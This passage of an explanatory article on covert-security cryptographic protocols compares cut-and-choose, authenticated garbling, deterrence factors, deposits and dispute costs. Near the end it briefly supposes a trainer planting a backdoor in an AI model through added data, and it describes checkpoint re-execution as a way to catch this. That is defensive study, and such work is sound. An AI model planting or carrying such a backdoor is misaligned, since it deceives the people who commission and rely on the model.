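Alice could also flip a bit in her share of a table to change the result. To prevent this, each bit comes with a tag. Bob holds a secret string Δ, which is the same for all her bits, and a separate random string K for each one. Her tag is K if the bit is 0, and the XOR of K and Δ if it is 1. With K = 0110 and Δ = 1011, the two possible tags are 0110 and 1101. If her bit is 0, she holds 0110. To pass the bit off as a 1, she would have to produce 1101, which requires guessing Δ. Her chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 16, or 2^-40 if the strings are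 40 bits long.

Each extra bit in the tag halves Alice's chance of forging it, while halving her chance of cheating undetected in a single run of cut-and-choose takes at least one more whole circuit.

The parties first need a stock of random bits shared and tagged in this way, along with shared and tagged products of such bits for the AND gates. They can prepare these before they know their inputs or even the function. A cheater might have compromised some of the products, so the parties again use buckets, combining several products into one that is safe unless all of them were compromised. As in LEGO, the work per gate shrinks slowly as the number of gates grows.

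Wang and colleagues compared the methods on two rented servers with a fast local connection and δ = 2^-40. Times are in milliseconds and leave out a set-up of about 20 milliseconds for a single run:

| Method | AES, single run | SHA-256, single run | AES, per run in a batch of 1,024 | SHA-256, per run in a batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest garbling | 2.1 | 9.6 | – | – |
| Cut-and-choose on whole circuits | 42 | 434 | 6.4 | 56.4 |
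| LEGO | 104.3 | 654.1 | 15.7 | 204.8 |
| Authenticated garbling | 16.6 | 157 | 6.7 | 84.8 |

For a single run, authenticated garbling was more than twice as fast as the best competing protocol. It had no such lead in batches, where cut-and-choose on whole circuits was faster for SHA-256, a standard hash function. A single run with full security still took 8 times as long as semi-honest garbling for AES and 16 times as long for SHA-256. Most of that time was spent on preparation before the inputs were known. Once they were known, authenticated garbling needed 0.93 milliseconds for AES.

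Since then, researchers have mainly reduced the traffic. The standard semi-honest method, half-gates, sends 256 bits per AND gate. In *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculate that an earlier version of authenticated garbling sends about four times as much, even with modern preparation. One of their two protocols sends 1.17 times as much as half-gates, or about 300 bits. The other sends 261 bits in each direction, or 1.02 times as much, so it takes almost no extra time on a connection that carries both directions at once. In that protocol, each party garbles a circuit and runs the other's, as in Mohassel and Franklin's two-circuit protocol, but the parties compare the value on every wire, which prevents the one-bit leak.

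*Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a semi-honest protocol that sends only one bit per gate secure against malicious parties, but relies on stronger cryptographic assumptions. In *Authenticated Garbling with Tensor Gates*, Khambhati, Vural and colleagues (2025) call authenticated garbling the leading framework for malicious security in a fixed number of rounds. They work on adding a shortcut for multiplying every bit of one string by every bit of another. For two 128-bit strings, the semi-honest version of the shortcut makes traffic proportional to 128 + 128 instead of 128 × 128.

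### What the cheapest covert protocols cost

Covert protocols have also improved. In *Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Hong, Katz and colleagues, 2019), Alice derives all her random choices for each of t copies from a separate seed. Bob obtains all but one of the seeds by oblivious transfer, so Alice doesn't learn which one he lacks. They then run the oblivious transfers for Bob's input keys once per copy. Bob enters his real input only for the copy he can't check, and zeros for the others.

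With the seeds, Bob can recalculate everything Alice should have sent in the other copies, including her messages in the transfers. If she offers a bad key in a transfer, he notices it as he would a bad circuit, so he no longer has to split his input bits into shares. With t copies the deterrence factor is 1 − 1/t, so two copies are enough for 1/2, whereas Aumann and Lindell's practical setting used three. Alice also signs her messages, which lets Bob prove to outsiders that she cheated.

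For a deterrence factor of 1/2, Hong and colleagues measured an overhead of 20–40% over the best semi-honest protocols, depending on the size of the circuit and the speed of the network. Liu, Lai and colleagues, in *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, give times from the same implementation for SHA-256 with eight copies, a deterrence factor of 0.875:

| Protocol | Local network | Wide-area network |
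|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | 38 ms | 1,080 ms |
| Covert, ε = 0.875 | 71 ms | 2,436 ms |
| Malicious | 612 ms | 17,300 ms |

Using eight copies takes about twice as long as semi-honest garbling, because Alice sends only one of the circuits in full. Full security takes 16 times as long as semi-honest garbling, the same ratio Wang and colleagues found for SHA-256 on other machines. By these figures, if Bob accepts a one-in-eight chance of missing a cheat, he gets his result seven to nine times sooner than with full security.

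Liu and colleagues' own protocol limits the harm from an undetected cheat to one leaked bit, as Mohassel and Riva's does, with only slightly more work. Each party garbles a full set of circuits, using the same seeds as the other party except for one. Each can therefore check the other's circuits against its own without garbling them again. For a deterrence factor of 0.9, Alice and Bob together garble or run 22 circuits instead of 20.

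### What remains of the discount

Accepting covert security now saves little traffic. For a function with a million AND gates and short inputs, a covert protocol sends about 32 MB at any moderate deterrence factor, because opened copies add almost no traffic. Cui and colleagues' lower-traffic protocol would send about 37.5 MB, so the saving is about 15%. With the earlier version of authenticated garbling, it would have been about 75%.

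The saving is larger with three-halves, a newer garbling method that takes 192 bits per gate. Hong and colleagues' protocol works with any standard garbling method, but Cui and colleagues knew of no authenticated version of three-halves. A covert protocol that used three-halves would send 36% less than the 300 bits per gate that Cui and colleagues' protocol sends.

Lowering the security of authenticated garbling saves even less. *Putting the Online Phase on a Diet*, by Faust, Hazay and colleagues, obtains covert security by shortening the tags. In Cui and colleagues' formula for total traffic, the tag length appears only once per gate. Cutting it from 40 bits to four would reduce traffic per gate from 300 bits to 264, assuming the formula still holds for such short tags. This would save 12% of the traffic but raise Alice's chance of cheating undetected from one in a trillion to one in 16.

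On a slow network, covert security may not save any time over full security. In Zhu and colleagues' timings for a circuit with 31 million AND gates, each opened copy took the two parties 27.8 seconds of garbling, and the copy they used took an extra 13.9. Five copies give a deterrence factor of 0.8 and add 125 seconds to a semi-honest run, while six add 153. At 10 Mbps, the extra traffic for full security would add 136 seconds. That figure leaves out the extra computation in authenticated garbling, so the break-even point is probably somewhat higher than five or six copies.

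On a fast network, the same extra traffic takes less than two seconds, so computation determines which protocol is faster. The covert protocol's sevenfold to ninefold lead in Hong and colleagues' implementation is still the best guide, though newer malicious protocols may have narrowed it. That lead also depends on a modest deterrence factor. If each additional copy of the SHA-256 circuit takes as long as the first eight did on average, the covert protocol would lose its lead at about 57 copies on the wide-area network and 69 on the local one, a deterrence factor of about 0.98.

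## Opening whole protocol runs and proofs instead of circuits

Cut-and-choose also works on computations other than garbled circuits. Bob can check a circuit by rebuilding it from Alice's seed, and he can replay any other program the same way if it takes all its random choices from a seed she committed to beforehand. A copy can therefore be any such computation, including a complete run of a protocol in which several parties exchange messages.

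*Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) applies this to semi-honest protocols for any number of parties. The general recipe is:

1. Each party commits to t seeds, one for each run.
2. The parties run the semi-honest protocol t times. In each run, they take all their random choices from the seeds for that run.
3. They pick one run at random to keep and reveal the seeds for the other t − 1.
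4. Everyone replays the opened runs and compares the messages. If they all match, the parties use the output of the run they kept.

Cryptographers call a general conversion like this a compiler. As with circuits, the chance of catching someone who tampers with one run is 1 − 1/t.

A party can't be allowed to choose its own seed, because a semi-honest protocol is secure only if each party makes its choices truly at random, and a replay would not expose a seed picked to give that party an advantage. In Faust and colleagues' protocol, each party therefore commits to a seed and then XORs it with a random string that the whole group generates after the commitment.

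Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi (2022), in *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability*, see the main challenge as choosing when to open the runs. If the parties open them too early, a cheater can still tamper with the rest of the run they keep. If they open them too late, they may reveal their private inputs, because replaying a run requires those inputs.

### Preparing random numbers before the inputs

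The timing is easy if a protocol has a preparatory phase without inputs. One such protocol is SPDZ, in which the parties calculate with numbers that they have split into random shares. To add two such numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties use up a multiplication triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all split into shares. Alice might hold the shares 3, 2 and 10, and Bob 4, 1 and 11, so that a = 7, b = 3 and c = 21.

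To multiply two secret numbers x and y, they disclose x − a and y − b, which reveal nothing because a and b are random. The product is

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

For x = 10 and y = 5, this gives 21 + 9 + 14 + 6 = 50. Alice and Bob can each calculate a share of the result on their own, because the formula never multiplies one secret number by another.

Producing the triples takes most of the work and doesn't involve anyone's input. If the parties produce t batches and open all but one, they reveal only random numbers that they will never use. They can then switch to a maliciously secure protocol for the remaining steps, which take little work. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin prove in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* that the combined protocol has the same deterrence factor as the preparation.

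In Yao's protocol, Alice builds the circuits, so only Bob has to check them. When two parties produce triples together, either could cheat, so both have to check. They could select the runs to open with a joint coin toss and treat a refusal to open them as cheating. This is not enough for some of these protocols, which also let an honest party prove to outsiders that the other one cheated, because Bob cannot prove that Alice stopped responding.

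In Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin's protocol, Alice and Bob therefore make separate selections and get the matching seeds by oblivious transfer. Each signs a record of all the runs before learning which ones the other has selected. Quitting after that doesn't help a cheater, because the other party already has the evidence.

The drawback is that the two selections together must leave at least one run unopened. Each party can therefore open fewer than half of the runs. With three runs they open one each, for a deterrence factor of 1/3. With five they open two each, for 0.4, and no number of runs gets them to 1/2. (Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin give the formula 1/2 − 1/k for k runs, which is exact when k is even.)

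The two parties can raise the deterrence factor above 1/2 by opening more runs and starting over whenever no run is left unopened. If each opens two of three runs, the deterrence factor is 2/3. They leave the same run unopened only one time in three, so they need three attempts on average, or nine runs. A deterrence factor of 0.9 takes an average of ten attempts with ten runs each, or 100 runs.

Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin estimate that with a deterrence factor of only 1/3, SPDZ's preparation would be about three times faster than the best maliciously secure version they knew of.

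### Real and dummy runs

Some protocols have no separate preparatory phase, and the parties have to enter their inputs at the start. They can then use dummy inputs in the runs they will open, as long as a cheater can't tell those runs from the real one. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2010) shows how to do this when a majority of the parties are honest.

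Their protocol uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a number so that a majority of the parties can recover it but a minority learns nothing from its shares. A short maliciously secure computation gives the parties two sets of shares, one for their real inputs and one for zeros, without showing them which is which. They run the semi-honest protocol on both sets and commit to their shares of both results. They find out which run used the zeros only after they have committed, and then they open and replay that run. If they find no fault, they combine their shares of the real result.

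A party who tampers with one run picks the dummy, and is caught, half the time, so the deterrence factor is 1/2. A cheater who is caught learns nothing, because the real result is still in shares. But every party has to replay the work of all the others, which with n parties raises each party's computation per gate from around n steps to n².

In a more efficient version, each party checks just one other. The parties draw a random number k, and each checks the party k places further around an imaginary circle. A cheater is caught only if it tampered with the dummy run and its checker is honest. In a group of five with two dishonest members, three of the four possible values of k give a cheater an honest checker, so the chance of being caught is 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/8. With an honest majority, the chance of an honest checker is always above 1/2, so the deterrence factor is at least 1/4 in a group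 of any size.

Before they draw k, the parties must commit to their records of all the messages they exchanged. Otherwise, two accomplices could wait to see which of them has an honest checker and then arrange their records so that the fault appears to lie with the other accomplice.

Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen estimate that their protocol needs about twice the resources of the semi-honest protocol, plus the work of preparing the inputs, which doesn't grow with the size of the computation. The factor of two is most accurate for communication. Each party's computation roughly triples, because the party takes part in two runs and also replays another party's work in one of them.

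*Efficient Three-party Computation* (Chen, 2019) uses more than two runs among three parties, at most one of whom is dishonest. The parties jointly toss coins to decide which runs get the true inputs and which get random ones, and none of them knows the outcome until they all reveal their parts. To change the result unnoticed, a cheater has to tamper with exactly the runs that use the true inputs. With eight runs the chance of guessing them is 1 in 256, so the deterrence factor is about 99.6%.

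### Splitting a party instead of copying a run

Neither of these protocols helps Alice and Bob, since two parties have an honest majority only if both are honest. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin use virtual parties to handle two parties with private inputs.

Bob plays m virtual parties. He splits his bid into m random strings whose XOR is the bid, and gives one to each party. Alice does the same with hers. All 2m virtual parties then run a semi-honest protocol that recombines the shares and computes the result. Before the run, Alice obtains the seeds of q of Bob's virtual parties without Bob learning which ones, and she can decrypt their shares of his bid. If Bob cheats, at least one of his virtual parties has to send a wrong message, and Alice is watching that one with probability q/m, which is the deterrence factor. She can watch up to m − 1 of Bob's virtual parties, because his bid stays hidden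 as long as she is missing one share.

Alice also has to see the messages that Bob's virtual parties send to each other. Bob encrypts these with a different key for each pair and sends them to her. She has a pair's key only if she is watching the sender or the receiver.

If Alice and Bob have three virtual parties each, and each watches two of the other's, the deterrence factor is 2/3. But they have to run a six-party protocol that stays secure even if five of the parties pool everything they know. They also need a preparatory phase, in which they use the compiler for protocols without inputs to generate the seeds and keys. They can complete this phase before they know their inputs or even which protocol they will run.

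### Why more checkers can mean less deterrence

Separate selections work much worse in larger groups. If all the other parties may be dishonest, an honest party can rely only on its own checks. But the selections of all n parties together must leave one run unopened, so each party can open at most (t − 1)/n runs out of t. The deterrence factor is therefore below 1/n.

Starting over doesn't help much either. To reach 1 − 1/t, every party has to open all but one of the runs, and all n of them have to leave the same one unopened. This takes t^(n−1) attempts on average. Faust and colleagues compare separate selections with a single selection for the whole group. The last column below multiplies their number of attempts by the number of runs in each:

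| Parties | Runs per attempt | ε with one shared selection | ε with separate selections | Attempts for separate selections to match the shared one | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1,296 | 7,776 |

These averages assume that the parties are honest. Dishonest parties could coordinate their selections to cover every run, forcing the group to start over forever.

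Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin also sketch a version of their virtual parties for larger groups. If a fraction c of the group is dishonest, and c is above 1/2, they give the deterrence factor as roughly (1 − c)/c. For a group that is two-thirds dishonest, this approximation gives 50%, but the exact expression gives about 39% in a very large group and 37% in a group of nine. The group of nine would have to run a protocol with 63 virtual parties. Scholl and colleagues think such protocols are unlikely to be faster in practice than existing maliciously secure ones.

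Larger groups also have to work out who cheated. Suppose Alice sends Bob a faulty message, and Bob uses it to calculate his next message to Carol. When Carol replays the run, Bob's message looks wrong, although he followed the protocol. Scholl and colleagues found that for this reason the multi-party protocol of Goyal, Mohassel and Smith can detect cheating without identifying the cheater, so it does not meet the definition of covert security.

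To find the culprit, the parties must trace the first message that deviates from the replay. Faust and colleagues have everyone send every message to the whole group, which multiplies the traffic by n − 1 but doesn't add rounds. One of Scholl and colleagues' two compilers avoids most of this extra traffic by having the parties broadcast evidence only if someone misbehaves. It selects the runs to open with a joint coin toss and counts a refusal to open them as cheating, so its chance of catching a cheater is 1 − 1/t in a group of any size. It doesn't produce proof of cheating for outsiders.

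### Locking the evidence in a time capsule

To produce proof that convinces outsiders, Faust and colleagues use time-lock encryption, which hides a message until someone has done a fixed amount of calculation. Their version uses repeated squaring modulo a large number. Starting from 3 and working modulo 77, for example, the first four squarings give 9, 4, 16 and 25. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. With a large enough modulus and enough steps, the sender can be fairly sure how long the message will stay secret.

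The parties first complete all t runs. A small maliciously secure computation then picks the run to keep and locks this choice and the openings for all the other runs in a puzzle. The same computation reveals the puzzle's contents to everyone only after every party has signed the puzzle and the records of the runs.

If a cheater quits before signing, she doesn't know which run the group will keep, so her decision can't depend on whether the others would catch her. If she quits later, the others solve the puzzle and get the evidence without her. The puzzle only has to take a little longer to solve than two rounds of communication, and nobody needs to solve it if everyone follows the protocol.

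The deterrence factor is 1 − 1/t for any number of parties, even if all but one are dishonest. Five runs give 80% at about five times the semi-honest computation, plus the work of creating the puzzle. That work doesn't grow with the size of the main protocol, but it can be enormous. Faust and colleagues' first design takes about 192|N|³ AND gates, where |N| is the length of the modulus in bits. A 2,048-bit modulus therefore needs 1.6 trillion gates, over 500 times as many as the BitVM3 circuit. They outline a change that would make the gate count grow with |N|² instead of |N|³. Someone also has to generate the modulus once without anyone keeping its factors, because anyone who knew them could open every puzzle immediately.

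Scholl and colleagues, who worked on the same idea at the same time, have the parties create their puzzles outside the maliciously secure computation. This makes the circuit much smaller and removes the trusted setup. But in a dispute, the parties have to solve n puzzles instead of one, and so does an outside judge. Faust and colleagues' puzzle comes with a short proof of its solution, which a judge can check quickly. Scholl and colleagues estimate that for a deterrence factor of 2/3, their protocols take roughly three times as long as semi-honest ones. For the TinyTable protocol, whose maliciously secure preparation is especially slow, they expect a speedup of at least ten times over full security.

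If most of the parties are honest, they don't need puzzles. *Efficient compiler to covert security with public verifiability for honest majority MPC* (Attema, Dunning and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with publicly verifiable secret sharing, in which a party splits a secret among the group and anyone can check that the shares are correct. If a cheater quits the protocol, the honest majority can reconstruct her secrets from their shares without waiting for a puzzle to open.

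This also removes the trusted setup and the general-purpose maliciously secure computation. Attema and colleagues report that computation and traffic are orders of magnitude lower at the same deterrence factor. The drawback, according to Dunning's *Developing a Multi-Party MPC Compiler with Covert Security and Public Verifiability* (2021), is that the protocol tolerates fewer dishonest parties. Time-lock encryption therefore remains the option for two parties and for larger groups that can't count on an honest majority.

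### Proofs with one-bit challenges

Some zero-knowledge proofs also work by opening part of what a party has committed to. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2025) describes a common type with three moves, in which the prover sends a commitment, the verifier sends a challenge, and the prover responds. In the logical-puzzle proof by Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, the challenge is a single bit because the verifier chooses between two requests.

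Teaching slides from NTUA, a university in Athens, give a simpler example. A prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls have different colours. The verifier hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, and asks her whether he did. She can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise she has to guess and is right half the time.

Each round halves a cheater's chance of escaping detection, so a proof needs 40 rounds to be nearly sound. If the prover has a reputation to lose, four rounds may be enough. They leave a cheater one chance in 16 of escaping, which is a deterrence factor (the probability of being caught) of 93.75%.

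Stopping after four rounds would not give the verifier proof of cheating he could show to others, because a cheater who can't answer a challenge can go silent. Oblivious transfer can prevent that silence. The prover signs and submits her answers to both possible challenges, and the verifier obtains one of them without her learning which. A cheater has to submit at least one bad answer in each round and can't take it back if the verifier chooses it.

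*Zero-Knowledge Protocols with PVC Security* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the first definition of publicly verifiable covert security for zero-knowledge proofs and a general method for converting proofs with one-bit challenges. For a deterrence factor of 93.75%, it reports a cost of about 20% "compared to the original protocol".

The 20% figure almost certainly means that the covert proof takes about a fifth of the work of the original proof, when the original is repeated often enough for full security. It is unlikely to mean 20% more work than the original, because the original already gives full security and nobody would do extra work for a version that misses one cheat in 16. Liu and colleagues also present their method as a substantial gain in efficiency.

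The saving in rounds depends on how many rounds the original has. If it has 40, four rounds account for 10% of its cost, and the other 10% would go towards making cheating provable to outsiders. If it has 128, four rounds account for only 3%, and most of the 20% would go towards that proof.

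## How much detection is enough: gains, penalties and the number of copies

A 93.75% chance of being caught may be enough to deter a bank that could lose its licence but far too low to deter an anonymous stranger. Aumann and Lindell note that a cheater may weigh the risk of being caught against the benefits of cheating, so they made the deterrence factor ε a number that users can set to suit their circumstances.

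A simple model shows how to tune it. Suppose Alice gains G if she cheats and Bob doesn't notice, and loses L if he catches her, both compared with behaving honestly. On average, an attempt brings her (1 − ε)G − εL. This is zero or less, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

ε ≥ G/(G + L).

If Alice would gain $900,000 by seeing Bob's bid and getting caught would cost her $100,000, Bob needs a deterrence factor ε of at least 0.9. The threshold stays the same if she keeps trying, since at ε = 0.9 he catches her on average nine times for every time she succeeds, so the penalties cancel her gain.

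Combining this condition with the two cost laws gives the number of copies. (The formulas are simple algebra on the published laws, not results from the papers on those protocols.) If Bob runs a single copy, ε = 1 − 1/t, so he needs

t ≥ 1 + G/L.

If he runs several and one good copy is enough, Lindell's ε = 1 − 2^(−s+1) gives

s ≥ 1 + log2(1 + G/L).

| Gain divided by loss (G/L) | Deterrence factor needed | Copies if Bob runs one | Copies if Bob runs several |
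|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 100 | 8 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 11 |

Two copies are enough whenever the penalty is at least as large as the gain. At G/L = 99, Alice breaks even against 100 copies, so a careful Bob would add a few. Against eight copies in Lindell's protocol, her best way to cheat is to spoil one. She then wins 99L with probability 1/256 and loses L with probability 1/2, so on average she loses about 0.11L.

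### What a caught cheater keeps

The condition assumes that Alice gains nothing if Bob catches her, as Aumann and Lindell's strongest definition guarantees. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021), which designs payments that make honesty the rational choice, also relies on this definition. Under the middle definition, Alice may learn Bob's bid even when he catches her, so the condition becomes ε ≥ G/L. At ε = 0.9, the penalty in the example would have to be $1 million instead of $100,000. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter her.

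Similar thresholds appear in work on auditing. In *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012), the owner of a database pays two rival servers to answer queries. Most queries go to only one of them, but the owner sends a random share α to both and compares the answers. The paper arrives at

α = G/(2F + 2P + G),

where G is what a server saves by cheating, F is the fine and P is the price of a query. This is the condition above for a cheater who loses F + P when the owner catches it and gains G/2 on average otherwise, apparently because each server gets only half of the unchecked queries. If cheating saves 10 cents, a query costs 20 cents and the fine is $1, the owner has to double-check 4% of queries.

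### A cheater whom no penalty deters

If Alice cheats regardless of the consequences, L drops out. Bob has to compare the cost of another copy, c, with the damage D that an undetected cheat would do to him. If he runs one copy and she cheats every time, his average cost is

c·t + D/t.

The first term rises with t and the second falls, and their sum is lowest when they are equal, at t = √(D/c). If D is 10,000 times c, he should ask for 100 copies. His total cost is then 200c, half of it for the copies and half for the damage he still expects.

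If he runs several copies, he minimizes c·s + D·2^(−s) instead. Each additional copy halves the expected damage, so he should keep adding copies until the next one would save less than it costs. The best s is the largest whole number for which 2^s is no more than D/c. For D/c = 10,000 this is 13, at a total cost of about 14c. (With Lindell's more cautious 2^(−s+1) in place of 2^(−s), it is 14.)

| Damage divided by cost per copy (D/c) | Best t, one copy run | Total cost | Best s, several run | Total cost |
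|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20c | 6 | 7.6c |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200c | 13 | 14.2c |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,000c | 19 | 20.9c |
| 1.1 trillion (2^40) | about 1 million | about 2.1 million c | 40 | 41c |

These figures treat opened and used copies as equally expensive and leave out the second computation in Lindell's protocol.

By this rule, cryptographers' conventional 2^-40 is the right choice when an undetected cheat would do between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion times as much damage as a copy costs. If a copy costs a thousandth of a cent, that damage is $11 million to $22 million, which is realistic for a large auction. When the damage is smaller, the extra copies cost little. At D/c = 10,000, using 40 copies instead of 13 raises the expected total cost by about 26 times the cost of one copy.

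Bob usually doesn't know which kind of Alice he is facing. Suppose that one partner in 100 cheats regardless, that the rest cheat only if they expect to gain from it, with G/L = 9, and that D/c is a million. Ten copies deter the rest. To account for the one who cheats regardless, Bob can multiply D by 1/100, which gives √10,000, or 100 copies. He should choose the larger number. If he uses several copies, the same calculation gives five copies to deter the rest and 13 to account for the one who cheats regardless.

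### Guessing someone else's gains

Bob may know how much a leak would harm him, but deterrence depends on how much Alice would gain from it, which she has no reason to tell him. Sometimes the setting limits her gain. *Improving Scalability, Privacy, and Decentralization of Blockchains and their Applications* (Schlosser, 2024) describes parties who compute a result in private and send it to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out money by fixed rules. If Alice falsifies the result, she can take at most the coins the contract holds. She might still sell what she learns about the other parties' inputs, and the contract doesn't limit how much she could earn from that.

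A wrong guess about G/L matters much more if Bob runs only one of the copies. If he assumes that G/L is 9 and it is really 90, he needs 91 copies instead of 10. If he runs several, he needs eight instead of five, so he can assume a high G/L and add only a few copies.

The penalty is often the less reliable part of the estimate. A ruined reputation means little to a party known only by an online account, who can open another. If a new account costs $1 and a successful cheat brings in $1,000, Bob needs 1,001 copies in one kind of protocol and 11 in the other. If the penalty L is zero, no deterrence factor below 1 is high enough to deter cheating.

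Near-sound protocols still work in that case because each attempt takes some effort. If each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent and succeeds with probability 2^-40, Alice would spend about $110 million on average before she succeeded.

### Putting the penalty in a contract

Another way to deal with throwaway accounts is to collect the penalty in advance. In *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2022), every party deposits the same amount, d, with a judge before the protocol starts. The judge can be a smart contract. If an honest party proves that someone cheated, the judge destroys the cheater's deposit and returns the others. The definition requires that, except with negligible probability, at least one dishonest party loses its deposit whenever an honest party detects cheating, and no honest party loses its own.

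Earlier protocols of this kind produced evidence that a judge could check only by replaying a whole run, which is far too expensive on a blockchain. Faust and colleagues have the parties commit to their internal state after every step, so the judge needs to recompute only one message. If the accuser and the accused disagree about what happened before that message, they use binary search to find the first entry where their records differ. An extended version narrows the dispute to a single gate.

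At prices from August 2021, an honest run with three parties cost about $71 in blockchain fees. The worst-case cost of a dispute rose from $239 to $828 as the number of gates in each step of the protocol increased from ten to a trillion.

The definition says that a cheater must lose d but not how large d has to be. The deterrence condition fills that gap:

d ≥ G(1 − ε)/ε.

For a gain of $1 million, the deposit has to be $1 million at ε = 0.5, about $111,000 at 0.9 and about $10,100 at 0.99. This assumes that the deposit is all Alice stands to lose. Faust and colleagues require Aumann and Lindell's strongest definition, under which a caught cheater learns nothing from cheating. If she could learn something and keep it, the deposit would have to be at least $1 million at any ε.

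More copies therefore allow a smaller deposit. With one used copy, d = G/(t − 1). *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) finds a similar relation for companies that run shared computer networks, where halving the frequency of audits doubles the minimum deposit when deposits provide most of the deterrence.

The best balance between the number of copies and the size of the deposit depends on how long the deposit is locked up. At 5% annual interest, locking up $1 million for a day costs $137. If each copy costs $1 and the deposit is locked up for a day, the cheapest combination is 13 copies and a deposit of about $83,000, for a total of around $24 per run.

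*BitPriv* (Alexopoulos, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2025) brings deposits to Bitcoin. One of its applications is a sealed-bid auction much like Alice and Bob's. The parties lock up collateral and run a garbled circuit on their own computers, with cut-and-choose as the deterrent. If one of them cheats, the other can prove it on the blockchain through BitVM. Fees are below $3 when nobody cheats. A dispute costs between $47 and $363, depending on the version of BitVM. Alexopoulos and colleagues had estimated about $507 in September 2025. They argue that the possibility of a dispute is enough to deter cheating. The same formula gives the minimum deposit, so a $1 million gain again requires a deposit of about $111,000 at ε = 0.9.

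But Alice has to believe that Bob would pursue a dispute. If she stands to gain $1,000 and ε is 0.9, the formula gives a deposit of only $111. If a dispute costs Bob $363, he loses money by pursuing it even if the contract awards him the whole deposit. If the contract destroys the deposit, as in Faust and colleagues' design, he has no financial reason to complain, however large the deposit is. For small stakes, the cost of a dispute may therefore determine the size of the deposit, and adding copies will not reduce it. Woll and colleagues observe that BitVM2's expensive disputes require bonds so large that only well-funded parties can take part.

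### When an honest party fails the check

A proof that honest parties never lose their deposits covers parties whose computers follow the protocol exactly. A software bug or a memory error can make an honest Alice look like a cheat. If each opened copy has a small probability q of failing by accident, opening t − 1 copies exposes her to a false accusation with probability of about q(t − 1). With the minimum deposit of G/(t − 1), her average loss is

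q(t − 1) × G/(t − 1) = qG.

Her average loss from accidental failures doesn't depend on the number of copies. With the minimum deposit, a gain of $1 million and one accidental failure per million copies, she loses an average of $1 per run, whether Bob opens one copy or 99. If he demands ten times the minimum deposit to be safe, she loses $10.

Rebuilding a circuit from its seed should give exactly the same bits every time, so q can be tiny. Less exact checks allow a much narrower range of audit rates. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes paying people to run AI models on their own machines, with their earnings held as collateral and a sample of their jobs audited. If an audit wrongly flags one honest job in 1,000, the highest audit rate that keeps honest workers' losses to about 1% of their earnings is nine times the lowest rate that deters cheating. If it wrongly flags one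 in 100, no audit rate does both. Changing the collateral doesn't help, since it scales both limits equally.

### When a few successes are enough

Deterrence based on average gains and penalties also fails if the value of cheating doesn't add up evenly. Kumaresan and Bentov (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Incentivize Correct Computations*, add a fine to the two-circuit protocol, which can leak one bit per run. They warn that this leak could be catastrophic for a server that holds a database or master keys, because an attacker can come back under different names. Even so, they think some leakage is probably worth accepting for much greater efficiency, provided that detected cheaters pay.

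In that protocol, Alice learns the bit whether or not Bob detects her. If she asks for a random 128-bit key one bit at a time, he detects her about half the time, so the whole key costs her about 64 fines. She could instead stop after 88 bits, having paid about 44 fines, and try the remaining 2^40 possibilities on her own computer. A fine that seems high compared with the value of one bit could be far too low to protect the whole key.

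A moderate ε is therefore easiest to justify where the parties have lasting identities, the penalty clearly exceeds the gain, and a leaked input soon loses its value. An auction bid between two established firms may meet these conditions. Two copies are then enough, with modest overhead. For a very large circuit, each copy Bob can leave out saves noticeable time and money.

For medical records or master keys, no fine restores what Bob has lost, so near-soundness is the safer standard. Using 11 copies in Lindell's protocol deters anyone with G/L up to 999 or slightly more, but a cheater who ignores penalties and makes 1,000 attempts under new names still has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Using 40 copies reduces that chance to about one in a billion and takes less than four times as much garbling. If Bob runs one of 1,000 copies and checks the rest, the same cheater's chance is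 63%, and reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 copies in every run.

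## Checking random segments of an AI computation

Few developers could afford to train a large AI model ten times so that someone else can inspect nine of the runs, but a single run already divides into parts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps, each using a batch of data. Developers periodically save the state of the run, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a crash. The steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment. Anyone who has the first checkpoint and the data can repeat the steps and see whether they lead to the second.

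Suppose Alice trains a model for Bob on her own computers. She might skip steps to save money, or add data that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the re-execution of segments as a way to prove who had trained a model. Bob can use it to check Alice's work:

1. Alice trains the model in N segments. She saves a checkpoint after each one and records which data it used.
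2. She commits to all of this by sending Bob fingerprints of the checkpoints and the data.
3. Bob picks q segments at random.
4. Alice gives him the checkpoints and data for those segments. He compares them with the fingerprints, repeats the steps, and compares his result with the checkpoint at the end.

Bob should also use the fingerprints to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the model he received. Otherwise, Alice could commit to the segments of an honest run and deliver a different model. These checks don't require re-running any segment, so Bob can do them for all N segments.

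### The chance of missing every altered segment

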